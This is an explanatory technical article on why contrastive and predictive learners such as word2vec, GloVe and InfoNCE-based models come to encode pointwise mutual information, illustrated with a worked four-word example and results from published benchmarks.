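# Why contrastive and predictive learners recover co-occurrence structure

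## Co-occurrence tables, embeddings and the two kinds of learner

A neural network converts each item it processes, such as a word, a photograph or half a sentence, into a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. This vector is the item's embedding, and the arrangement of all a model's embeddings is its representation. Representations have a geometry in which some embeddings lie close together, some point in opposite directions and some form regular shapes. Since 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published word2vec, a fast method for training word embeddings, researchers have repeatedly found that much of this geometry reflects how often items occur together in the training data.

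Contrastive and predictive learners both recover co-occurrence structure. Contrastive training teaches a model to score pairs that occurred together higher than random pairs. Predictive training teaches it to give high probability to whatever follows an input, such as the next word or the correct label. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) describe both kinds of model as learning co-occurrence relations, as part of a larger claim that different models converge on one table of these relations. A narrower question is why either kind forms such a table internally, since nobody programs it in.

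### What counts as a co-occurrence

In text, two words usually count as co-occurring when they appear within a set distance of each other, called a window. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, a chapter of their language processing textbook, use a window of four words on either side. In the snippet "followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", *cherry* co-occurs with *pie* and with *dessert*. Counting co-occurrences across a large body of text (a corpus) produces a table with one row per word and one column per neighbour. In their Wikipedia counts, *cherry* appears near *pie* 442 times and near *computer* twice, while *digital* appears near *pie* 5 times and near *computer* 1,670 times.

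The experimenter chooses the width of the window, and this choice affects which words come out as most similar. In an experiment that Jurafsky and Martin cite, the words most similar to *Hogwarts* were the names of other fictional schools when the window covered two words on each side, and *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy* when it covered five. Huh and colleagues define the window for any stream of observations, not only words, and add up the probability of every pair that falls within a fixed stretch of time.

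Images need a different rule. *Contrastive Learning as Kernel Approximation* (Tsiolis, 2023) describes the common choice in computer vision, which is to make two altered versions, or views, of one picture, such as two different crops. The two views form a positive pair. Nobody could fill in the co-occurrence table for crops by counting, because the exact same crop almost never appears twice. But the table still exists as a set of probabilities, where each entry is the chance that the procedure produces two particular crops together.

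Labelled data can also be put in a co-occurrence table. Tsiolis treats a labelled dataset as a sample from a joint distribution over inputs and labels, so a photograph and the label "dog" are a pair that occurred together. The table is now rectangular, with a row for each input and a column for each label. Text for a language model can be arranged the same way, with a row for each stretch of preceding text and a column for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

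### From counts to pointwise mutual information

The joint probability P(a,b) is the share of all pairs that consist of a and b. The marginal probability P(a) is the share that have a in first place, whatever comes second; it is the total of a's row. If a and b had nothing to do with each other, the joint probability would equal the product P(a)P(b). Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares the two:

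PMI(a,b) = log [ P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information is positive when a and b appear together more often than chance, zero at chance and negative below it. Robert Fano introduced the measure in 1961, and Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks applied it to words around 1990.

An example in *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, shows why the division matters. It uses only the 11,716 pairs formed by four words and five neighbours, and ignores all other pairs. *Information* occurs with *data* 3,982 times, nine times as often as *cherry* with *pie*. But *information* and *data* are both so common in this table that they would make up 32% of pairs by chance, and they actually make up 34%. *Cherry* and *pie* occur together about 21 times as often as expected by chance. In natural logarithms, the PMI is about 0.07 for the first pair and 3.04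 for the second.

The definition of PMI isn't specific to words, and *Generative Representation Learning for Scalable Latent Tokenization* (2026) applies it to two views of one data point. But a PMI table estimated from real text is partly noise and partly undefined. A pair that never occurred gets log 0, which is minus infinity. Negative values in general need a huge corpus, because two words that each make up a millionth of the text should co-occur by chance only once in a trillion pairs. With less text, it's hard to tell whether they co-occur less often than chance or just haven't co-occurred yet. Very rare words also tend to get very high values. Anyone proving a theorem about PMI has to fix these problems or assume them away.

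### A language of four words

Suppose a language had only four words, each with probability 0.25, that form two pairs, *snow* with *ski* and *beach* with *surf*. A word occurs with itself or with its partner with joint probability 0.10, and with either word of the other pair with joint probability 0.025. If words occurred independently, every joint probability would be 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625. The ratios of the actual joint probabilities to this value are 1.6 and 0.4, so the PMIs are log 1.6 = 0.470 and log 0.4 = −0.916. Each cell below shows the joint probability and then the PMI.

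| | snow | ski | beach | surf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **snow** | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.025 / −0.916 |
| **ski** | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.025 / −0.916 |
| **beach** | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.100 / 0.470 |
| **surf** | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.025 / −0.916 | 0.100 / 0.470 | 0.100 / 0.470 |

The rows for *snow* and *ski* are identical. Pairs from this language contain no information that could separate the two words, whatever the learner.

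### Writing a table as dot products

We can compare this table with a set of embeddings by using their Gram matrix, which lists the dot products between all pairs of embeddings. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, so (1, 2) · (3, −1) = 3 − 2 = 1. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. The Gram matrix determines every length and angle, so it fixes the geometry of the embeddings up to rotating or reflecting the whole arrangement. If a model's Gram matrix equals the PMI table, the lengths and angles of its embeddings encode exactly the co-occurrence structure in that table.

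Embeddings are usually too small to store the full co-occurrence table. A vocabulary of 50,000 words makes a table of 2.5 billion cells, while 50,000 embeddings of 300 numbers each contain 15 million numbers. The embeddings therefore have to compress the table, and the standard way to do that is with eigenvectors.

A pattern assigns one number to each word, such as +1 to *snow* and *ski* and −1 to *beach* and *surf*. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives each word a new number, which is the sum of the entries in its row, each multiplied by the pattern's number for that column. *Snow* gets 0.470 + 0.470 + 0.916 + 0.916 = 2.77. *Ski* gets the same, and *beach* and *surf* get −2.77. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 2.77, so the pattern is an eigenvector of the table with eigenvalue 2.77. The flat pattern, +1 for every word, is another eigenvector, with eigenvalue −0.89.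 The remaining two eigenvectors contrast *snow* with *ski* and *beach* with *surf*. Both have eigenvalue zero because the two words in each pair have identical rows.

Any symmetric table is the sum of its eigenvectors' contributions. Each eigenvector, scaled to length one, contributes to each cell its eigenvalue times its entry for the row times its entry for the column. In the cell for *snow* and *ski*, the mountain-against-sea eigenvector contributes 0.693 and the flat one contributes −0.223, for a total of 0.470. Low-rank factorisation keeps the few largest contributions and drops the rest. Carl Eckart and Gale Young proved in 1936 that no other table of the same rank comes closer to the original in total squared error.

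The PMI table has a negative eigenvalue, so it can't be the Gram matrix of any set of vectors. If it were the Gram matrix of four vectors, the squared length of their sum would equal the total of all sixteen cells, which is −3.57, but a squared length can't be negative. The same argument rules out any table with a negative eigenvalue, because adding the embeddings together, weighted by the entries of an eigenvector of length one, gives a vector whose squared length is the eigenvalue. When no eigenvalue is negative, we can always construct the embeddings by taking a word's entries in the eigenvectors and multiplying each by the square root of its eigenvalue. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, build word2vec embeddings this way from a table close to PMI, setting any negative eigenvalues to zero.

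Setting the eigenvalue −0.89 to zero in the four-word language leaves one coordinate per word, 0.833 for *snow* and *ski* and −0.833 for *beach* and *surf*. The dot products are then 0.693 within each pair and −0.693 across pairs. Each is 0.223 higher than the table entry it should match, and the error is the same everywhere because the example happens to be symmetric.

Another solution is to use two sets of vectors. Word2vec stores two vectors for each word, one for when it is the target and one for when it is a neighbour, or context. If *snow* and *ski* have the target vector (0.833, 0.472), *beach* and *surf* have (−0.833, 0.472), and the context vectors are the same except that the second coordinate's sign is flipped, then the dot products between targets and contexts match the PMI table exactly, including its negative eigenvalue.

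### What each learner trains on

Word2vec's main algorithm is contrastive. From the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam" it takes *apricot* and *jam* as a positive pair, and it makes negative pairs by matching *apricot* with random words such as *aardvark*. The score of a pair is the dot product of its two vectors, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−score) converts it to a probability that the pair is real. Training moves the vectors for *apricot* and *jam* closer together and those for *apricot* and *aardvark* further apart. Jurafsky and Martin contrast this yes-or-no task with the harder task of a neural language model, which must assign a probability to every possible next word.

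That spreading uses the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. In the four-word language, the neighbour of *snow* is *snow* or *ski* with probability 0.4 each and *beach* or *surf* with probability 0.1 each. A model that gives all four words probability 0.25 has a cross-entropy of log 4 = 1.386. A model that gives the true probabilities has a cross-entropy of 1.194, the lowest possible, so minimising cross-entropy means matching the true conditional probabilities.

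Many contrastive learners use a softmax as well. In the standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, the candidates are one positive and a batch of negatives, and *Contrastive Mutual Information Learning* (2025) accordingly treats it as a classification among as many classes as the batch has members. What separates the two kinds of learner is what the candidates are. A predictive learner's softmax runs over a fixed list of answers, and its ideal score for answer b after input a is log P(b|a), plus any constant for that input. A contrastive learner compares real pairs with independently drawn ones, so how common b is on its own cancels out. The two targets differ by exactly that term:

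log P(b|a) = PMI(a,b) + log P(b)

Since the four words are equally common, the extra term is −1.386 for every word and cancels in the softmax. In English the term varies widely between words, so a predictive learner's scores must also reflect that *the* is much more common than *aardvark*.

Contrastive and predictive learners recover co-occurrence structure mainly because, under both losses, the best possible score for a pair depends only on how often items occur, individually and together. When the scores are dot products, the vectors must encode those frequencies, even though neither loss explicitly includes a co-occurrence table or a geometric constraint. How much of the table the embeddings preserve depends on what one means by "recover".

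### Three meanings of "recover"

**Matching the values**, the strictest sense, means that each dot product equals the corresponding PMI, perhaps shifted by a constant. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved this for word2vec's targets and contexts. The shift is −log k, where k is the number of negative pairs per positive one, so with k = 5 the ideal score for *snow* and *ski* is 0.470 − 1.609 = −1.139. The proof requires vectors long enough for every dot product to vary independently of the others, and practical embeddings are shorter than that.

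**Matching the leading patterns** is the best an embedding can do with fewer dimensions. With one coordinate, the embedding of the four-word language keeps the mountain-against-sea pattern and loses the flat one. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this from finite tables to continuous data. The D-dimensional fit to PMI with the smallest squared error keeps the D largest patterns, and what it misses depends on how quickly the remaining patterns shrink. Contrastive learners, however, do not minimise squared error. Levy and Goldberg point out that word2vec's loss penalises errors on frequent pairs more heavily, so when there are too few dimensions to fit every pattern, its solution can differ from the plain eigenvector solution.

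**Matching up to a linear map** is looser still. It means that any two models that fit the data equally well have embeddings related by a matrix. In the two-set solution above, we can multiply the second coordinate of every target vector by ten and divide the second coordinate of every context vector by ten. All sixteen scores stay the same, but the angle between the targets *snow* and *beach* falls from 121 degrees to 20. *Snow* and *ski* still coincide, and in a larger vocabulary straight lines and parallelograms would be preserved, but lengths, angles and nearest neighbours can all change. So even when a model's target–context scores match every PMI value, they don't determine the Gram matrix of its word embeddings. A learner that uses one set of vectors on both sides of the dot product doesn't have this freedom, because only rotations and reflections leave all its scores unchanged.

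## Word vectors as factors of a co-occurrence table, 2013 to 2016

Word2vec began as a predictive learner. For each word of a text, its skip-gram model assigns a probability to every possible neighbour, using a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, called this impractical because the computation for each training step grows with the size of the vocabulary, which often has between 100,000 and 10 million words. They replaced the softmax with negative sampling, which requires less computation and made the model a contrastive learner.

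### Skip-gram with negative sampling

For each word in the text and each of its neighbours, the algorithm draws k random words as negatives. It then adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Here w is the word's vector, c is the neighbour's context vector, n₁ to nₖ are the context vectors of the random words, and σ is the logistic function. The first term rises with the score of the real pair, and the others rise as the scores of the random pairs fall. The algorithm then moves on to the next pair.

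Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negatives for small datasets and 2 to 5 for large ones. They draw the negatives in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, so rare words appear a little more often among the negatives than in the text. They also skip frequent words at random, removing each occurrence of a word with frequency f with probability 1 − √(t/f), where t is about 0.00001. This removes 97% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 1% of the text.

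They tested the vectors on analogies such as "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", which they answered by adding and subtracting vectors. 300-dimensional vectors trained with five negatives on a billion words of news got 59% right. Training took 38 minutes. Skipping frequent words cut that to 14 minutes and got 60% right, while a tree-based shortcut to the full softmax took 41 minutes and got 47%. The method worked, but it wasn't clear what the dot products were converging to.

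### The best score for one pair

Levy and Goldberg derived the answer, PMI − log k, by collecting every term in the training objective that involves one particular pair. A pair (w, c) comes up as a positive in proportion to P(w,c). It comes up as a negative in proportion to k P(w)P(c), if the negatives follow plain word frequencies. Writing x for the score w · c, the pair's share of the objective is

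P(w,c) log σ(x) + k P(w)P(c) log σ(−x)

The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), so setting the derivative of the whole expression to zero gives

P(w,c) σ(−x) = k P(w)P(c) σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this simplifies to

eˣ = P(w,c) / (k P(w)P(c)), or x = PMI(w,c) − log k

Real occurrences of a pair push its score x up, random ones push it down, and the best score is where the two balance. In the four-word language with k = 5, *snow* and *ski* make up 0.1 of the positive pairs, and 0.3125 random *snow*–*ski* pairs are drawn for every positive pair of any kind. The two balance when eˣ = 0.1/0.3125 = 0.32. At that score, the model gives the pair a 24% chance of being real, which matches the true share, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3125). Raising the frequencies used to draw negatives to the power 3/4 changes only P(c), which becomes the adjusted frequency.

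The derivation treats x as a free number, so it generally needs vectors with about as many dimensions as there are words. With fewer dimensions, some scores must differ from their targets, and the derivation doesn't determine which.

Even the constant −log k then takes up room in the vectors. Suppose we train the four-word language with k = 5 and one coordinate per vector. If the coordinate separates mountain from sea, the loss can't go below 4.13. If all the words share one vector and every score is −log 5, the loss is 2.70. Two coordinates can represent both the distinction and the constant, and they reach the optimum of 2.54. A one-dimensional word2vec therefore gets a lower loss by storing the constant than by storing the only distinction in the language. With 300 dimensions, using one for the constant makes little difference.

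### Factorising the table directly

If word2vec implicitly factorises a table, we can build the table and factorise it explicitly. Levy and Goldberg tried this on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a window of two words on each side and a vocabulary of 189,533. Because PMI is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, they replaced every negative entry of PMI − log k with zero. They used the rows of this shifted positive table as very long word vectors, or compressed them with a singular value decomposition (SVD), which extends the eigenvector method to tables that aren't symmetric.

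Levy and Goldberg first measured how far each method's vectors were from the optimum of word2vec's objective. With 1,000 dimensions and one negative per positive, word2vec missed the optimum by 7.4% and SVD by 24%. With 15 negatives, word2vec missed by 6% and SVD by 265%. They suspect that the many zero cells pull the SVD solution towards a table of zeros. They also report that the uncompressed positive table comes within 0.0001% of the optimum, which is hard to reconcile with the formula. In the four-word language with k = 5, every entry of PMI − log k is negative, so the positive table contains only zeros, and its loss is 64% above the optimum.

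A better value of the objective didn't reliably mean better word vectors. The table below gives each method's best result over three values of k, with 1,000 dimensions for SVD and word2vec. Scores on the similarity tests are rank correlations with human ratings.

| Test | Shifted positive PMI | SVD | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim353 (similarity) | 0.687 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
| MEN (similarity) | 0.721 | 0.735 | 0.716 |
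| Mixed analogies | 65.5% | 56.7% | 61.9% |
| Grammatical analogies | 46.6% | 44.8% | 62.7% |

The three methods are about equal on similarity. Word2vec is far ahead only on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest". Levy and Goldberg conjecture that this is because word2vec gives extra weight to frequent pairs, which SVD does not, and grammar depends on common words such as *the* and *had*.

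### GloVe and the missing constant

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, designed a factorisation on purpose, starting from ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of 6 billion tokens, *solid* was 8.9 times as likely to appear near *ice* as near *steam*. For *gas* the ratio was 0.085. For *water*, which is related to both, it was 1.36, and for *fashion*, which is related to neither, it was 0.96. Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between the vectors for *ice* and *steam*, multiplied by the context vector for *solid*, to give the logarithm of this ratio. This works if each dot product equals log P(k|i), the log probability of context k near word i. They replaced the part that depends only on the word with a free number, a bias, and gave each context a bias too:

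wᵢ · cₖ + bᵢ + bₖ = log Xᵢₖ

Here Xᵢₖ is the number of times i and k occur together. GloVe fits this equation by weighted least squares on the non-zero cells, since 75% to 95% of the cells are zero and log 0 is undefined. A cell's weight is (X/100)^¾ for counts below 100 and 1 for higher counts, so rare pairs count for less and very frequent ones don't dominate.

The log co-occurrence count of two words is their PMI plus a term for each word's frequency and a constant. If the biases absorb those extra terms, the dot products equal PMI, but the loss does not require this split.

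With 300-dimensional vectors trained on 6 billion tokens, GloVe scored 71.7% on word analogies and skip-gram scored 69.1%. An SVD of the raw co-occurrence counts X scored 7.3%, and an SVD of log(1 + X) scored 60.1%. Taking logarithms made a much bigger difference than the choice between GloVe and skip-gram.

The biases help even when all words are equally common. In the four-word language, the one-coordinate embedding's dot products were all too high by 0.223, which is log 1.25. Adding log 1.25 to every entry of the PMI table changes 0.470 to log 2 and −0.916 to −log 2. The eigenvalue of the flat pattern rises from −0.89 to zero, while the mountain-against-sea eigenvalue stays at 2.77. One coordinate now reproduces the table exactly, with *snow* and *ski* at √(log 2) = 0.833 and *beach* and *surf* at −0.833.

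GloVe can put this constant in its biases and use the same vectors for words and contexts. Word2vec has no biases, and its only constant is −log k, where k is the number of negatives per positive. This equals log 1.25 when k = 0.8. When k is 1 or more, the flat pattern's eigenvalue is negative, so word2vec can fit the table exactly only if its word and context vectors differ.

### Why a few hundred dimensions can be enough

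Levy and Goldberg's proof needs very long vectors, but in practice short ones work better. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, explained how short vectors could fit PMI by making an assumption about how text comes about. In their model, a "discourse vector" of length one represents what the text is currently about. It drifts slowly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and at each step the text gains a word w with probability

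P(w | discourse c) = exp(c · v_w) / Z_c

Here v_w is a fixed vector for the word, and Z_c is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Arora and colleagues also assume that the word vectors point in all directions about equally. They prove that Z_c is then almost the same for every discourse, so we can treat it as a constant Z.

The rest of the derivation is short. Two neighbouring words have almost the same discourse vector, so their joint probability is the average of exp(c · (v_w + v_w′)) over the sphere, divided by Z². With many dimensions, the dot product of a fixed vector with a random point on the sphere is close to a normal distribution, and the average of its exponential has a known formula. It gives

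log P(w,w′) ≈ |v_w + v_w′|²/2d − 2 log Z

log P(w) ≈ |v_w|²/2d − log Z

Subtracting the log probabilities of the two words from their joint log probability cancels the squared lengths and Z, and leaves

PMI(w,w′) ≈ v_w · v_w′ / d

A wider window adds a constant. The number of dimensions has to be large enough for the normal approximation. It also has to be much smaller than the number of words so that the word vectors can spread evenly in all directions.

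The four-word language shows what goes wrong when d is too small. A one-dimensional version of the model generates it exactly. The discourse is either +1 (mountain) or −1 (sea), and both words of a pair come from the same discourse. Under the mountain discourse, *snow* and *ski* each have probability 0.444, and *beach* and *surf* each have probability 0.056. The word vectors are 1.03 for *snow* and *ski* and −1.03 for *beach* and *surf*, and Z is the same for both discourses. But the product of two word vectors is 1.06 for words from the same group and −1.06 for words from different groups, while the PMIs are 0.470 and −0.916. They differ because a discourse with only two possible values is far from normally distributed.

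Arora and colleagues tested the assumptions on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 68,430. For 1,000 random discourse vectors, Z was mostly within 10% of its average. The model predicts that the squared length of a word's vector rises linearly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the measured correlation between the two was 0.75. Under the model, GloVe's biases correspond to these squared lengths.

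The vectors fit PMI less well than log joint counts, with an average error of 17% compared with 5%. Most of the log probability cancels in PMI, so the same approximation error is larger relative to what remains. The theory shows that text generated from a few hundred hidden dimensions has a PMI table that short vectors can fit, but the small number of dimensions is an assumption about language that the tests support only indirectly.

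### Which patterns training learns, and in what order

None of this determines which low-dimensional fit word2vec finds. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved this for a close approximation of the algorithm. They use one negative per positive and one set of vectors for words and contexts, and they replace the logistic loss with its Taylor expansion for small scores. For a pair with joint probability Pᵢⱼ and score x, the simplified loss is

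Pᵢⱼ (x²/4 − x) + PᵢPⱼ (x²/4 + x)

Setting its derivative to zero, as Levy and Goldberg did with the full loss, gives the best score:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

M* is the difference between the actual and chance co-occurrence, divided by their average. PMI equals M* + M*³/12 plus smaller terms, so the two are close for most pairs. In the four-word language, M* is 0.46 within pairs and −0.86 across them, while PMI is 0.47 and −0.92. They differ most for words that never occur together, where PMI is minus infinity and M* is −2.

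Completing the square turns the total loss into a sum of squared errors between dot products and M*, with each cell weighted by Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ. No efficient method is known for low-rank factorisation with arbitrary weights. Karkada and colleagues therefore reweight the pairs so that every cell counts equally, and argue that word2vec's skipping of frequent words has a similar effect. The Eckart–Young theorem then implies that the best d-dimensional embeddings are the top d eigenvectors of M*, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the four-word language, this puts the words at 0.81 and −0.81, close to the 0.83 from PMI.

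The simplification also shows how the vectors develop during training. If they start out very small, they quickly line up with the eigenvectors, and each eigenvector then grows on its own. Its strength, the squared size of the embeddings along it, follows an S-shaped curve:

s(t) = λ / (1 + (λ/s₀ − 1) e^(−λt))

Here λ is the eigenvalue and s₀ is the initial strength. The strength stays near zero, then rises quickly and levels off at λ. It reaches half of λ at about t = (1/λ) log(λ/s₀), so a pattern with half the eigenvalue takes roughly twice as long. The model therefore learns the patterns one after another, from the largest eigenvalue down, until it runs out of dimensions. Stopping training early has the same effect as using fewer dimensions. The formula is exact when the vectors start aligned with the eigenvectors. For a random start, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that drops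 small terms and leave a rigorous proof to later work.

The theory was compared with real training on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and 200 dimensions. The simplified model's patterns appeared at the predicted times and sizes, although training used random batches and initial weights that weren't especially small. Real word2vec followed a similar course, but its patterns mixed slightly as they grew. In a separate experiment on a smaller corpus, the Taylor expansion hardly changed the learning curves, while the equal weighting separated the steps cleanly.

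The three largest patterns corresponded to biography, government and geography in both models, while those ranked around hundredth had no obvious meaning. The benchmark results below include explicit factorisations of three tables.

| Method | Analogies | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorising M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
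| Factorising positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorising PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

PMI does badly because least squares uses up the available dimensions fitting its huge negative entries, which belong to pairs that hardly ever co-occur. M* has no such entries, and building and factorising it takes about ten minutes on a home graphics card.

The M* result also weakens Levy and Goldberg's conjecture about frequent pairs. Factorising M* gives all cells equal weight and still comes within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies, so most of word2vec's lead over positive PMI seems to come from the values in the table. However, the two experiments used different corpora and analogy sets, and Karkada and colleagues don't give separate scores for the grammatical analogies, where that lead had been largest.

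### When word and context vectors differ

A single set of vectors can't capture patterns with negative eigenvalues, but this does little harm at 200 dimensions. The model can use only the 200 largest eigenvalues, and 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues of M* on Wikipedia were zero or positive.

Standard word2vec keeps context vectors separate from its word vectors, and Tsiolis gives a linguistic reason for this. The dot product of a word vector and a context vector measures how related two words are, in the sense that they occur together. Users of embeddings usually want to know how similar two words are, in the sense that one could replace the other, and the dot product of two word vectors captures that better.

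With separate context vectors, it is again possible to stretch the word vectors and shrink the context vectors without changing any score. The loss is the same for all these solutions, so which one is reached depends on training. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that starts with the two sets of vectors equally spread out in every direction of the embedding space. Training in very small steps preserves this balance. Vectors that start out tiny also stay nearly balanced, because the imbalance begins near zero and such training keeps it constant.

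The balanced solution scales each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, so the Gram matrix of the word vectors is the table with its negative eigenvalues made positive. The context vectors differ from the word vectors only in the sign of the components with negative eigenvalues. In the four-word PMI table, the PMIs are 0.470 within pairs and −0.916 across them, but the word-to-word dot products are 0.916 and −0.470. *Snow* is still closer to *ski* than to *beach*, and every word–context score still matches its PMI exactly.

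## Contrastive losses as estimates of a probability ratio, 2010 to 2020

Before word2vec, *Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) introduced the method of training a model to tell real data from random data, to solve a problem in statistics.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Many statistical models give each possible data point a positive score, which must be divided by the total score of all possible data points to become a probability. For images, nobody can compute that total. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a model, needs this division because without it, raising every score would always improve the fit.

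Noise-contrastive estimation avoids computing the total by turning the problem into classification. It mixes every data point with ν noise points drawn from a known distribution and trains a classifier to tell data from noise. If a point u has probability density p(u) in the data and q(u) in the noise, the odds that it came from the data are p(u) / (ν q(u)). The classifier calculates these odds with the model's number for u in place of p(u), so it does best when the two are equal. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) proved that this is the only optimum, as long as noise can occur wherever data can. At the optimum, the model's numbers add up to one without being constrained to do so.

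The noise should resemble the data, because if it looks very different, the classification is too easy and the model learns little about the data's structure. When noise and data have the same distribution and the model is already normalised, the variance of the estimates is 1 + 1/ν times that of maximum likelihood, where ν is the number of noise points per data point. The variance is therefore twice that of maximum likelihood when ν is 1, and 1.1 times when ν is 10.

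The same method works for pairs. The data are now pairs that occurred together, with probability P(a,b), and the noise consists of independently drawn pairs, with probability P(a)P(b). A logistic classifier's best score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is real:

score(a,b) = log [ P(a,b) / (ν P(a)P(b)) ] = PMI(a,b) − log ν

With ν = k, this is Levy and Goldberg's result for word2vec. Gutmann and Hyvärinen knew the noise distribution, so they could multiply the ratio by it to recover the probabilities of the data. For speech or images, nobody can write down a formula for P(a)P(b), but shuffling the pairs produces samples from it, and samples are enough to learn the ratio.

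### Contrastive predictive coding and InfoNCE

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, used this approach to learn from speech, images, text and simulated 3D environments. For speech, one network converts every 10 milliseconds of sound into an embedding, and a second network summarises the embeddings so far in a context vector. The model then has to pick out the embedding that actually came next, up to 12 steps ahead, from a set of random ones. Predicting the sound or image itself would use up most of the model's capacity on detail. An image can contain thousands of bits of information, while a label with 1,024 possible values contains ten.

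The InfoNCE loss uses one anchor a and N candidates, one drawn from P(b|a) and the other N − 1 from P(b). The loss is minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the candidate drawn from P(b|a).

To find the best scores, suppose that the i-th candidate, bᵢ, is the real partner. The probability of drawing this set of candidates is then P(bᵢ|a) multiplied by P(bⱼ) for every other candidate. Dividing by the product of all N marginal probabilities leaves the ratio rᵢ = P(bᵢ|a)/P(bᵢ). Every candidate is equally likely in advance to be the real partner, so Bayes' rule gives

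P(bᵢ is the real partner) = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_N)

The model's own probability for bᵢ has the same form, with exp(score/τ) in place of r, where τ is the temperature. Cross-entropy is lowest when the two probabilities agree for every set of candidates, which requires exp(score/τ) to be proportional to r. The factor of proportionality may differ between anchors, because each softmax involves only one anchor and the factor cancels. Since log r is the PMI, the best scores satisfy

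score(a,b)/τ = PMI(a,b) + c(a)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. In the four-word language, with *snow* as the anchor and *ski* and *beach* as candidates, the ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. *Ski* is the real partner with probability 1.6/(1.6 + 0.4) = 0.8, and the model assigns it the same probability whenever its score for *ski*, divided by τ, is log 4 higher than its score for *beach*, divided by τ.

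Van den Oord and colleagues tested the speech embeddings by training a linear classifier on them to recognise which of 41 speech sounds was being spoken. It got 64.6% right, compared with 39.7% for standard hand-designed features and 74.6% for a network trained on the labels. As with words, the size of the window mattered. A model that predicted only 20 milliseconds ahead reached 28.5%, hardly better than the 27.6% of an untrained network.

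### The free term for each anchor

Because c(a) is arbitrary, a model could add 3 to all of *snow*'s scores without changing the loss. These scores would still rank the candidates for *snow* correctly, but we couldn't compare them with the scores for *beach*.

A symmetric score removes this freedom. If the model uses the same encoder for both items, score(a,b) = score(b,a). PMI is symmetric too, so subtracting the equation for (b,a) from the one for (a,b) leaves c(a) = c(b). Huh and colleagues point out that c must therefore be constant.

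CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with captions, has separate encoders for the two, so this argument doesn't apply. But its loss has two halves, one for picking the caption for an image and one for picking the image for a caption. The first allows a free term for each image, and the second a free term for each caption. Both halves are minimized only if the two terms are equal for every image and caption, which again leaves a single constant. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) accordingly give PMI plus a constant as the optimum in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*.

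Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, removed the remaining constant by sometimes showing the model only random candidates and adding "none of these" as an answer. The best score is then exactly the PMI. They predicted that two proteins interact if their estimated PMI exceeded a threshold. Ordinary InfoNCE can't do this task because its free term shifts the scores by an unknown amount. For ligands and receptors, the new estimate ranked an interacting pair above a non-interacting one 97% of the time.

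### Temperature and unit length

Many contrastive learners scale every embedding to length one. The dot product of two embeddings is then the cosine of the angle between them, so score/τ lies between −1/τ and 1/τ. The free term can only shift all of an anchor's PMIs by the same amount, so an exact fit is impossible if the anchor's highest and lowest PMIs differ by more than 2/τ. At τ = 0.5, the largest probability ratio can be at most e⁴, or about 55, times the smallest. At τ = 0.1, the limit is about 485 million times. CLIP learns its temperature, τ, during training.

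In one dimension, the only unit vectors are +1 and −1. If we put *snow* and *ski* at +1 and *beach* and *surf* at −1, the scores divided by τ are 1/τ within pairs and −1/τ across them. The corresponding PMIs are 0.470 and −0.916, which differ by 2 log 2. The fit is exact when 2/τ = 2 log 2, or τ = 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. The constant c is then log 1.25, the same number that GloVe can store in its biases but that word2vec has no parameter for.

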